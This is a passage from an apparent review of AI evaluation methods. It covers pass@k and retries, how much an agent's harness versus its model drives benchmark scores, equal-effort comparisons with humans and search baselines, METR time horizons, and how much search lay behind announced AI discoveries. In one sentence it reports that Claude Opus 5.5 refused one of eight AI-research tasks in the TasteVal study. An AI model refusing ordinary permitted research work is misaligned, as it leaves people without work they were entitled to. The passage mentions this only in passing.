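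In *Herding CATs*, Agostino and D'Souza (2026) separated first attempts from retries for 22 small models running on ordinary computers. Each model tried 115 practical tasks, with up to five retries and a message about the error after each failure. About 80% of the successes came on the first attempt. Retries added about 20 percentage points on web search tasks but only about 3 on tasks that required delegating work to other agents.

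Even the gain on web search is smaller than it looks. The models completed about 55% of these tasks, which implies that they completed about 35% on the first attempt. If every attempt had a 35% chance of success, five retries would have raised the total to 92%. Most of the tasks the models failed at first must therefore have been ones they could rarely do.

Agostino and D'Souza also found that models with more first-attempt successes tended to gain more from retries, and they infer that retries help only when a model can learn from the error message. That may be right, but retries would produce some of this pattern even if the models learned nothing from the error messages. A model with a 2% chance of success per attempt gains little from five more attempts, while a model with a 30% chance gains a lot. Rerunning the retries without the error messages would show how much the models learned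 from those messages.

### Whether a rare success shows ability

Researchers disagree about whether a model shows ability or luck when it solves a problem only after many attempts. Much of the argument concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts problems and a program rewards its correct answers. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes an influential earlier finding that this training often raises pass@1 but fails to raise pass@k at large k, and sometimes lowers it. If rare successes show ability, the training mostly makes models more dependable at problems they could already solve. But the comparison at large k reveals little about ability if those successes are luck.

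*Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) argues that a model that fails a problem once may still have the "latent ability" to solve it, and that pass@k tests whether the correct reasoning exists anywhere among the model's possible outputs.

Dragoi and colleagues take the second view. Their strongest example uses probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. The untrained model solved every problem within 8,192 attempts, but guessing at random among those values would solve about 97% of them within 100. On a less familiar set of similar problems, the untrained model did better than the trained ones when given many attempts per problem. Its advantage shrank sharply when the researchers counted only problems it solved on at least 2.5% of attempts.

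*Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests keeping k, the number of attempts, between 2 and 32 to limit the effect of luck. This is reasonable for open-ended mathematics, but no single range works for every test, so the evaluator should estimate how well guessing would do before choosing k. On a question with five options, 32 blind guesses are almost certain to include the right one, whereas luck could not plausibly explain a correct 40-letter string even after a million attempts.

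A correct answer can also come from flawed reasoning, which graders miss when they compare only final answers. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), a Microsoft report, studies such solutions. An evaluator can read the few successful attempts at a hard question to see whether the reasoning or evidence supports the answer.

Part of the disagreement comes from how pass@k behaves. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) shows that the hardest problems determine the result at large k, because the model has already solved the easier ones. Suppose training raises a model's success rate on one problem from 50% to 90% but lowers it on a harder one from 2% to 0.5%. Its pass@1 over the two problems rises from 26% to 45%, while its pass@64 falls from 86% to 64%. The fall doesn't mean that the trained model can no longer solve the harder problem, but it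 would need about four times as many attempts, which matters to someone who has a good checker and relies on many attempts.

The newest experiments give conflicting results. *What Broke &amp; Why* reports that training raised a model's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633, and concludes that the training doesn't expand what a model can do. Those pass@64 scores are consistent with solving 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so the drop may come from a single problem, which is far too little evidence for such a general conclusion.

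*AuXSpec* (2026), which trains models to write precise specifications of what a program should do, found the opposite: the trained model stayed ahead of its starting model at every k. After 256 attempts, it had solved 96.3% of the problems, compared with 85.7% for the starting model. It solved 33 problems that the starting model didn't and missed only one that the starting model solved. Specifications are much harder to guess than numbers from a short list, so this is better evidence that training enabled the model to solve more problems in practice. *INFUSER* found both patterns in one model, which stayed ahead of its starting model on four mathematics tests up to k = 128 but fell behind on a test of general reasoning after k = 4.

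In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model as a search agent on 200 HotpotQA questions. They then ran the original and trained agents 64 times on each of 100 new questions that required two searches, the second depending on the results of the first. On a single attempt, the trained agent did slightly worse than the original (33.5% against 36.3%). Over 64 attempts, the trained agent solved 81 questions and the original solved 77.

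The evidence doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that the training gave the agent new capabilities, including the ability to solve questions that the original couldn't solve with any number of attempts. The trained agent solved five questions that the original missed, and the original solved one that the trained agent missed. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. An agent with a 1% chance of solving a question on each attempt would fail all 64 attempts more than half the time, so the original may have solved some of the five with more attempts.

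The comparison with a third agent is more convincing. This agent, trained to imitate expert searches on the same 200 questions, solved only 73 of the new ones. The agent trained by reinforcement solved nine questions that the imitator missed, and missed only one that the imitator solved. Extra attempts help little when an agent keeps trying the same searches, and the imitator averaged only 15 different sequences of searches per question over 64 attempts, compared with 40 for the original agent.

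An evaluator can settle many of these disputes by looking at individual questions. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) sorts problems by how often the original model solves them, from easy to never solved, which shows where the trained model gained or lost. Running the original model more times can then show whether it sometimes solves the problems that only the trained model had solved. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt has less than a 1% chance of failing 500 times in a row. If the original fails all 500 attempts, and guessing couldn't have produced the trained model's answers, training has probably added an ability that no practical number of extra attempts can replace.

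## Separating the model from the software around it

Retries, votes and automatic checkers usually belong to the harness, so correcting for repeated attempts already removes part of the harness's effect on a score. The remaining effect can be large. Zhang and colleagues cite Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 45.9% of the tasks on the programming test SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. The six leading models were all within 4.9 points of one another in the standard harness, so comparing two of them in different harnesses could easily rank the weaker model higher.

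### One harness for every model, or a grid

Zhang and colleagues accept two designs for comparing models. An evaluator can lock the harness, running every model in the same one, or build a grid, running every model in each of several harnesses. The smallest useful grid has two models and two harnesses. In both designs, the tasks, computing environment, grader, model settings and limits on steps and time must stay the same.

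A locked harness is much cheaper, but the ranking it produces may not hold in another harness. The harness can also hide differences between models by doing too much of the task itself. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case from its own benchmark, in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The harness retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8.

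The grader had contributed to the tie by checking only the form of each submission, not whether the records were correct. When the researchers left all these jobs to the model and graded the records for correctness, eight models' scores ranged from 0 to 0.974 on a scale from 0 to 1. Neither change alone was enough to separate the models. Some of the zeros may exaggerate the differences, because the models now also had to write out the entire cleaned set of records, and a weak model could make sensible decisions but fail at that step.

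Likewise, if a search agent's harness writes the queries and picks the pages, a locked-harness test reveals little about how well the models search. The evaluator should choose a harness that leaves the model the decisions the test is supposed to measure.

Running every model in every harness shows whether the ranking stays the same across harnesses, but the number of runs grows quickly. Three models in three harnesses, with two runs each, require running the whole test 18 times.

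### Dividing up the variation

A complete grid lets the evaluator divide the variation in scores into four parts. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, write the score from one run of the whole test as:

y = μ + αₘ + βₕ + γₘₕ + ε

Here μ is the average score over the whole grid. The model effect αₘ is the model's average across all harnesses minus μ, and the harness effect βₕ is the harness's average across all models minus μ. The interaction γₘₕ is what remains of the pair's average score after subtracting μ, αₘ and βₕ, so it is positive when a harness suits a model unusually well. The last term, ε, is the run's score minus the pair's average.

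Scores in Zhang and colleagues' grid averaged 58.1% overall. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.9 points more than that, and the most elaborate harness averaged 5.1 points more. Adding both differences to the overall average gives 64.1%, but GPT-5.4 scored 63.5% in that harness, so the interaction between model and harness was −0.6 points. The 63.5% is the average of two runs that scored 64% and 63%, each half a point from that average.

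The evaluator turns these effects into shares by squaring each one, adding up the squares over every run in the grid, and dividing by the total variation. The four shares add up to 100% if every pair has the same number of runs. With only one run per pair, the evaluator can't tell a real interaction from chance.

### Similar models in very different harnesses

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 with three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They ran each pair of model and harness twice, with up to 50 steps per task. The minimal harness gave the model its whole history in order, returned raw error messages and never retried a failed tool call. The improved harness summarised older steps, retrieved relevant ones and retried after some failures. The full harness also checked each step, monitored for repeated actions and could return to an earlier state.

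| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the harness moved GLM-5.1's score by 13 points and each of the other models' scores by 8.5. Changing the model within a harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5 points. On average, the variance across harnesses for a given model was 7.8 times the variance across models for a given harness. In the same results, the harness accounts for 87% of the variation, the model for 3%, their interaction for 9% and repeated runs for 1%.

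All three models used fewer tokens in the full harness than in the minimal one, so higher token use doesn't explain the gains. GPT-5.4's total fell from 18.9 million to 10.0 million.

But the design made a large ratio likely. The researchers chose these models because their scores on a public coding leaderboard were almost identical (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6), and they built the minimal harness as a bare baseline. Without that harness, the ratio falls from 7.8 to about 3.3, and Kimi K2.6's score differs by only 1.5 points between the other two harnesses. Zhang and colleagues limit their argument to long tasks and models of similar ability, and they don't claim that 7.8 applies everywhere. Within those limits, the experiment is good evidence that an ordinary-looking choice of harness can matter more than the choice between two leading models.

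Run-to-run noise seems unlikely to explain the differences between models. The two runs of each model-harness pair never differed by more than one point, while the models differed by at least 2.5 points in every harness. However, the runs agree surprisingly closely for agents that make up to 50 partly random decisions per task, so two runs may understate the noise.

The small number of tasks is a bigger problem. If two models get different results on 20 of the 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 4.5 points, so a 5-point gap could easily come from the choice of tasks. The harness effect is more believable because every model scored higher at both steps, from the minimal harness to the improved one and from the improved one to the full one.

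The same doubt applies to the changes in ranking. If you compare each pair of models across each pair of harnesses, the order reverses in six of the nine comparisons. Three of those reversals depend on a gap of half a point, which is the difference made by one task in one of the two runs.

### Other harness swaps

*DeltaScience* (2026) gives stronger evidence for a single swap. It tested agents on 65 scientific problems, such as reconstructing the boundary of a fusion plasma, with five runs each. The model HY4 scored 27.3 in the CodeBuddy harness and 38.3 in the DSH harness, a gain of 11.0 points with a 95% interval from 6.7 to 15.4. Replacing HY4 Flash with HY4 in CodeBuddy added 5.1 points, and replacing DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with HY4 in DSH added 6.0.

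Part of the 11-point gap may exist because CodeBuddy couldn't operate some of the scientific tools. Both models scored zero in it on the 11 tasks that required planning with specialised tools, but those tasks account for only about 2 points of the gap. HY4 also did better in DSH on simulations, data analysis and open-ended design, and the gap was still 8.6 points when the researchers left out runs that had timed out.

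The comparison with the model swaps is weaker because only one model ran in two harnesses and the swapped models were fairly similar. The best configuration scored 61.3 and the worst 19.8, but they differed in both model and harness, so it's unclear how much of the gap came from each.

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues also report large harness effects on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. They ran three models in four harnesses on 15 tasks, with one attempt at each task, and changing the harness moved one model's success rate by as much as 0.267, or four tasks. If a model had a 50% chance of solving each task, its best and worst results in four identical harnesses would also differ by about four tasks on average. The expected difference would be somewhat smaller with real tasks, which vary in difficulty, but the result is still far too weak to show that the harnesses differed.

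### Studies in which the model mattered more

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ran eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks. Each model ran in a shared harness, Terminus-2, and in one made by its own developer. After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, the range of model effects was 5.2 times the range of harness effects. If models and harnesses varied equally, the range for eight models would normally be about 1.4 times the range for four harnesses.

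They also found that a single general factor explained most of the variation in scores across the 16 model-harness combinations. A harness that helped on every benchmark would contribute to this factor, just as a strong model would, so the factor doesn't show that the model matters most, although some people interpret it that way. The comparison of model and harness effects is the relevant evidence for whether the model or the harness matters more.

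*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) analysed 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified using a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each task's difficulty. Across all the runs, the model accounted for 53% of the variance in ability, the harness for 38% and the particular pairing for 9%. However, 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one harness, so the data could hardly separate the model's effect from the harness's.

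Bulut therefore repeated the analysis on 35 runs in which every model appeared in at least two harnesses and every harness ran at least two models. The model's share rose to 81% and the harness's fell to 14%, although the interval for the harness ran from 2% to 39%. In a larger set of runs from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks, the model's share was 88% and the harness's was 8%. These estimates come from submissions in which teams chose the model and harness together, so if the best teams also used the strongest models, some of the effect of their engineering could be counted in the model's share.

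Public records of agent runs need checking before anyone uses them to estimate how much of the variance in scores comes from the model and how much from the software around it. Bulut found one run with a reported score of 69.6% whose detailed file marked every task as failed, and another with a similar error. Including those two runs would have raised the variance attributed to particular pairings of model and software more than fivefold.

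*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) also found that the model mattered more than the harness. It tested three models in each of three harnesses on 642 programming tasks. The task accounted for 31.7% of the variance in results, the model for 2.65%, the harness for 0.29%, and the interaction between model and harness for 0.36%, leaving 65.0% unexplained. The model and harness shares are small partly because the analysis used individual passes and failures instead of average scores, so the total variance includes differences between tasks and chance results. Of the variance due to the model, the harness and their interaction, the model accounts for about 80%.

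Even that figure depends heavily on one model. Inkling scored between 84.1% and 91.6% depending on the harness, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored between 95.6% and 97.7% in every harness, so a better harness could have raised their scores only slightly. The harness had a larger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 1.3 million in another.

### How the selection of models changes the answer

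*MedicalHarness* covers a wider range of work, including medical calculations, searches through long patient histories, data analysis and browser tasks. Five open models attempted 107 tasks in five harnesses, three times each. On average, the model accounted for 58% of the variance, the harness for 12%, the interaction between model and harness for 12%, and differences between repeated runs for 18%.

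| Study | Models | Harnesses | Model share | Harness share | Interaction share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 3, closely matched | 3, from bare to elaborate | 3% | 87% | 9% |
| *MedicalHarness* | 5 open models | 5 released products | 58% | 12% | 12% |
| Bulut, SWE-bench Verified | 10 | 10 | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Bulut, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 55 | 45 | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Dan and colleagues, without tasks or residual | 3 | 3 | 80% | 9% | 11% |

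The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because Bulut measured estimated ability and the pairing share in that study includes some run-to-run variation. But much of the disagreement comes from which models and harnesses each study included. If Zhang and colleagues had added a weaker model that scored 30%, 35% and 40% in their three harnesses, the ratio of harness variance to model variance would have fallen from 7.8 to about 0.2, even though the harnesses hadn't changed.

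*MedicalHarness* shows this with real results. On the patient-history questions, the ratio was 0.64 with all five models, so changing the model mattered more than changing the harness. With the same questions and harnesses but only the three models in the paper's main table, the ratio was 1.45, so changing the harness mattered more.

There is therefore no general answer to whether the model or the harness matters more. An evaluator should test the options that somebody is choosing between. A company deciding between two leading models needs to test both models in each harness it might use. Including a very weak model would make the choice of model seem to matter more without helping the company decide.

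Stronger models might depend less on their harness, but the evidence is mixed. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks. Models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses on one measure of success (a correlation of −0.73), but not on another (+0.16).

### Why more tasks may not fix a ranking

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied how reliably current tests rank models. Their main data came from nine benchmarks covering web browsing, programming, science and customer service. Overall, they found no clear difference between the amount of variation due to models and the amount due to harnesses, so the study doesn't settle which matters more.

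They measured reliability as the share of variance that reflects lasting differences between the things being ranked. For models, it is:

M / (M + T/t + H/h + R/(t × h))

M is the variance between models that persists across tasks and harnesses. T is the variance from models doing relatively well on particular tasks, H is the variance from models doing relatively well in particular harnesses, and R is the remaining variance. The test has t tasks and h harnesses.

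Adding tasks shrinks only the terms divided by t. If M is 4, H is 2 and there are two harnesses, reliability cannot exceed 4 / (4 + 1), or 80%, even with infinitely many tasks. Using four harnesses would raise this limit to 89%.

Across the nine benchmarks, reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking complete agents, but from 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking the models inside them. Infinitely many extra tasks would have raised the model figures by at most about 0.10. The lowest figure came from Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing test with 300 tasks but only two harnesses, where unlimited tasks would raise reliability from 0.148 to just 0.153. Estimates from two harnesses are very uncertain, so the exact figures should be treated with caution. But the formula limits how much extra tasks can help when there are few harnesses, so anyone paying for a larger test of models should consider adding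 a harness before adding more tasks.

Hardy and colleagues also found an 84% probability that harnesses had a larger effect than models on which tasks an agent solved. Agents with different harnesses can therefore have the same average score while solving different tasks.

### Finding out what the harness contributed

A harness can improve a score by helping the model reach better answers or by making sure it submits an answer at all. *MedicalHarness* separated these effects on the calculations and patient-history questions. In nine of ten comparisons, the harnesses differed more in how often agents submitted an answer than in how well agents scored on the questions they answered in every harness. With the model Qwen3.6, for example, 50 of 96 calculation runs in one harness reached the one-hour limit. An evaluator who reports only accuracy could mistake these unfinished runs for poor medical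 reasoning.

To find which component is responsible, the researchers built a simple harness and switched off one feature at a time. Without summaries of earlier steps, Qwen3.6's success on browser tasks fell from 44% to about 5%, because its history overflowed the input limit in 67 of 72 runs. This effect is easy to exaggerate because the researchers had set a low limit of 65,536 tokens so that the agent would need summaries. The five released harnesses summarised in only 2–5% of runs.

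Another change required the model to find its tools through a search function and call them through a special command. Qwen3.6 found the tools but tried to call them directly by name, which the harness rejected. On the calculations, it used about three times as many tokens for the same success rate. A model can therefore look inefficient because the harness requires an unfamiliar kind of tool call.

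### One agent or several with the same number of tokens

A harness can also divide a question among several agents, but a team could do better simply by using more tokens. Token use predicted most of the variation in Anthropic's BrowseComp results. Zhang and colleagues cite an increase of 2.1 to 2.2 points on SWE-bench Pro from adding a search subagent, but that comparison didn't hold tokens equal. None of the grids described here varied the number of agents while keeping total tokens fixed, so they can't show whether a team is better.

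A fair test would give one agent and a team the same model, tools and total tokens, including those used by the lead agent, and accept one answer from each. McFadyen and colleagues ran a test close to this when they compared one long run with ten short ones, but they counted the short runs as a success if any of the ten succeeded. Unlike ten separate runs, a team has to choose one answer, but its members can also share what they find.

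How the evaluator counts tokens can change the result. A single agent that adds 2,000 tokens in each of 50 steps processes about 2.5 million tokens, because it rereads its context at each step. Five agents with separate contexts could each take about 22 such steps for the same total, giving the team 110 steps instead of 50. If the evaluator counts only newly added tokens, the team also gets 50 steps.

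Counting processed tokens is reasonable if the aim is to match computing work, but the team's advantage then comes partly from having shorter contexts. The evaluator should report both counts and give separate results for questions that a team can split up and questions whose clues have to be solved in order. A useful control is a group of agents that work separately and vote on an answer. If the coordinated team does no better than this group, sharing information probably isn't helping.

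### The objection that users get both together

Users always use a model through a harness, so separating the two may seem artificial. Zhang and colleagues accept this for deployment, where a better harness is a real improvement and people should judge the agent as a whole. Results from Hardy and colleagues support that approach, since current tests rank complete agents much more reliably than models. Someone choosing between two finished products can test both and doesn't need to know how much the model and the harness each contributed.

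They reply that a claim about models still requires separating the model from the software around it. If a laboratory reports that its new model is five points better but has also changed the harness, the result doesn't show what another developer would gain by switching models, because that developer will use the model in different software.

Separate estimates can also help predict results for combinations that nobody has tested. When Bulut predicted results for new pairings of familiar models and harnesses, the average error was 7.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 4.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Using the model's average score in other harnesses gave errors of 7.2 and 4.9, so knowing the harness added little. Predictions with errors this size can rule out clearly unsuitable models, but a developer choosing between two similar ones still has to run both in the harness that users will get.

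## Comparing the agent with others at equal effort

The invented agent's score of 58% would be unimpressive if a short script scored 55% on the same questions with the same search tool and budget. The script might search for each clue separately and submit the name that appears on the most pages. An evaluator learns little about the agent's judgement from questions the script also gets right, and more from those only the agent gets right, because extra resources can't explain that difference.

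A single failure by the script could be bad luck, so it needs several runs at each question. If it fails n times in a row, its chance of success on each run could still be as high as this, at the usual 95% confidence level:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails ten independent attempts in a row, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is still 26%. After fifty straight failures, it is 6%. The comparison is also unfair if the other model fails because it writes tool calls in the wrong format, since this makes the agent look better than it is.

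### Choosing a rival and a unit

A simple automated search shows how much the tools and budget can achieve with almost no judgement. Giving an older model a larger budget shows whether a newer model can do something new or only does the same work with a smaller budget. Human experts show whether a task is hard for people who know the subject, but they are expensive, so studies tend to have few of them. The evaluator should give whichever of these it compares with the agent the same tools, number of submissions and score feedback as the agent.

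"Equal effort" also needs a unit, and every unit hides something.

| Unit | What it hides |
|---|---|
| Attempts | The work behind each one, which could take two minutes or ten hours |
| Tokens | The computing behind each token, which is usually greater in a larger model |
| Money | The reasons for a difference in cost, such as salaries, discounts or better engineering |
| Hours | The number of agents or people working at the same time |
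| Experiments | The size of each one, since a single experiment can contain many trials |

Tokens don't measure a person's effort, and hours can be very misleading when comparing a person with an agent. *LiveBrowseComp*'s human searchers worked for at least two hours before giving up, but an agent can read hundreds of pages in that time. It makes sense to give both the same amount of whichever resource is scarce for the people who will use the agent, and to also report effort in a second unit.

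### Board games with the search switched off

Game-playing programs make it unusually easy to compare performance with and without search. AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go, has a neural network that rates possible moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure that uses the network to look ahead. An evaluator can switch off the search and play the move the network rates highest.

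*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) compares a Go system with and without looking ahead during play. It uses Elo ratings, on which a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 75% of games. The full system, with five seconds per move, had a rating of 5,185, and the network alone had 3,055. Looking ahead therefore added 2,130 points, a gap so large that the network alone would almost never beat the full system.

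The full system was not mostly brute force, since its network played well even without search. AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion in 2015, had a rating of 3,144 and ran its search on 176 graphics processors. Going by their ratings, the newer network would win about 37% of its games against AlphaGo Fan without looking ahead at all.

The network's judgement also came from search, since it was trained to predict the moves that its own search selected. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how far training compute can replace search during play. Jones trained about 200 networks to play Hex, in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board, and varied how much they searched before each move. On the largest board, each tenfold increase in training compute let an agent play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search, until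 it was no longer looking ahead.

Two search agents with equal token budgets may differ in the same way, because one developer did more of the work in advance, during training. The better-trained agent is more competent, but comparing only the effort each agent uses at run time leaves out the effort that went into training it.

Jones also found that an agent with twice its opponent's training compute won about two-thirds of their games. A lottery would give the same result if each player drew one random number per unit of compute and the highest number won. Jones says this match may be a coincidence, and it isn't exact. With ten times the compute, the measured trend implies winning about 95% of games, while the lottery gives 91%.

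The lottery is still a useful warning, because even a player with no skill would improve steadily with more compute. It also shows why equal effort matters. Two players with the same number of draws each win half the time, so an agent that wins 75% of the time at equal compute must have more than luck. In the lottery, an opponent would need three times as many draws to match it, so we can express skill as a multiple of effort.

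### Testing the choice of experiments

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, used such a multiple to compare AI models with human researchers on eight tasks from AI development, such as choosing the best text to train a small language model on. The person or model being tested proposed experiments in words and interpreted the results. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code without being told whether it was working for a person or a model, so differences in programming ability shouldn't affect the comparison.

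Human experts and AI models could each use one H100, a graphics processor common in AI research, for up to 40 hours. Only time when the processor was busy counted towards this limit, so they could think without using it up, but each run had to end within 120 hours. The researchers recruited 24 experts, with at least two for each task, and used the best of about three human attempts on each task as the standard. Each model made six attempts at each task.

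The main measure, the compute multiplier, is the computing time the experts needed to reach a given score divided by the time the model needed. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its lead looks different on other measures from the same study.

| Measure | Claude Opus 5.5 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Speed in reaching the same score, by computing time | 2.3 | 1 |
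| Final score, relative to a weak starting solution | 1.14 | 1 |
| Experiments proposed per run | 24 | 49 |
| Average cost per run | $282 | $9,123 |

The first two rows are compatible because scores rise slowly late in a run. A researcher who is 2.3 times as efficient reaches the experts' 40-hour score after about 17 hours, but may gain little in the remaining 23. The choice of measure affects the trend even more. The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, while their final scores relative to the experts have doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023. The first trend is relevant to somebody short of graphics processors, and the second to somebody who wants the best possible result.

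The 2.3 is also an indirect measurement against people. A direct comparison doesn't count any improvement beyond the experts' best score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compared Opus 5.5 with an older model, Opus 5.0, and converted the result using models they could compare with both Opus 5.0 and the experts. This is sensible, but the conversion rate varied as much as ninefold between tasks.

Their formula can also exaggerate a lead. It counts all 40 hours of the weaker run, even if that run stopped improving earlier. Suppose an expert reaches their final score after 25 hours and a model reaches the same score after 20. The formula gives the model a multiplier of 2, although the expert took only 1.25 times as long.

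The choice of human standard works the other way, since it compares the best of several people with a model's average run.

There is no reason to expect these biases to cancel exactly. The wide interval is a better guide than the point estimate of 2.3 because there were only eight tasks, and only seven for Opus 5.5, which refused one.

The experts proposed twice as many experiments as the model, so the model doesn't seem to have won by trying more things. But Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, put several training runs into one experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time, so the number of training runs would better measure how much each side tried. Cost is also an unstable measure, because in early tests a small change to how the software reused earlier text made the models about five times cheaper to run without affecting their results.

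Because the comparison didn't count thinking, Jaffe and Sherburn also tested Opus 5.0 with more of it. They made the model keep working while each experiment ran, until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. On six tasks, this made it 1.38 times as efficient with computing time, although the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes no improvement. Opus 5.0 was then statistically indistinguishable from the newer Opus 5.5, at a total cost 42% higher. Six tasks are too few to establish that the two models are equal, but more thinking may let the older model close part of the gap.

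The automatic scoring probably helped the models as well, because anyone who can score every idea quickly needs less judgement about which to keep. On four tasks, the researchers hid the scores and the scoring method from the models. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. Neither drop was statistically significant, and the experts had been able to see their scores.

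The models succeeded with known methods. In 540 of their final submissions, the study found no component new to the research literature. It found none in the experts' submissions either. The results are good evidence that Opus 5.5 can choose and combine existing ideas efficiently, but they don't show that it can invent new ones.

### Human hours as a measure of difficulty

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model would complete half the time. A ten-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are. The model may work for more or less than ten hours, and its budget may differ from a person's. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, in the original results, the length of task that leading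 models could complete doubled every four months. In *AI R&amp;D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated this work in November with tasks that should take people far longer.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation produced its earlier estimates for most tasks by paying skilled professionals to try them and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, and a fourth gives up after eight, the task counts as a two-hour task.

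Leaving out the failures makes tasks look shorter and models look weaker. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the estimated speed of progress is more reliable than any single horizon estimate.

The people timed on these tasks knew less about each project than someone who worked on it every day, so they probably took longer, which raises the horizons. On one group of tasks they could use AI, and *WeirdML Time Horizons* points out that this would shorten the human times and lower the horizons. Jaffe and Sherburn, by contrast, didn't let their experts use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

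METR gives agents token and time limits, then checks whether they were high enough. This is a reasonable way to find out what a model can do with ample resources, but it doesn't equalise effort. To equalise it, an evaluator could cap the cost of each run at the cost of the human work. At the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn used for salaries, an agent could spend about $1,200 on a task that takes a person ten hours.

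Each agent runs each task six times independently and, as with avg@k, the extra runs only make the estimate more precise. An agent with a 50% success rate overall can still succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

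METR also tries to exclude long tasks that are only collections of short ones. It would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. This matters when comparing a person with a large team of agents, because the team could finish all the problems quickly even if it couldn't solve anything harder.

The time a task takes people is an uneven scale for measuring its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as those that take 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

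The horizons also provide little information about work that nobody can check automatically. METR's November update included some tasks of this kind, such as designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

### Discoveries made with heavy search

An agent that solves an open problem has succeeded where everyone else who tried had failed, but records rarely show how much effort the others made or the agent's failures on other problems. Suppose a company's agents try 100 open problems and have a 1% chance of solving each. They have a 63% chance of solving at least one, and the company's announcement might look just like one from a company whose agents could solve most of them.

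In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). If they all ran the whole time, they worked 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work by one agent.

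A computer checked the proof, so making many attempts couldn't have gotten a wrong proof accepted. If the agents could also check individual steps as they worked, the limit on how much blind attempts can contribute wouldn't apply, though the agents would still have had to think of the steps.

The origin of the method is less clear. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took it up after hearing of unpublished work by him and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If the agents started with the right method, they deserve credit for carrying out a very difficult plan. If they had to find it among many others, they also deserve credit for choosing it.

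*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (Terence Tao, November 2026) describes a heavily AI-assisted proof that Buckmaster and Alpöge released that month. The proof covers the case with no outside force, so a small team working with AI could solve a closely related problem. A comparison at equal effort would require knowing how much computing the team used.

To judge OpenAI's result, readers would need the agents' original instructions and records of any earlier failed runs. Runs with fewer agents would show whether the problem needed 10,000 of them, and runs without a suggested method would show how much a suggestion helped. The company's unsuccessful attempts at similarly difficult problems would show how selective the announcement was.

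The attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, allows a better comparison with humans. HAWK had survived two years of expert review when Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved its key strength. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026). HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, which is strong evidence that the attack was sound.

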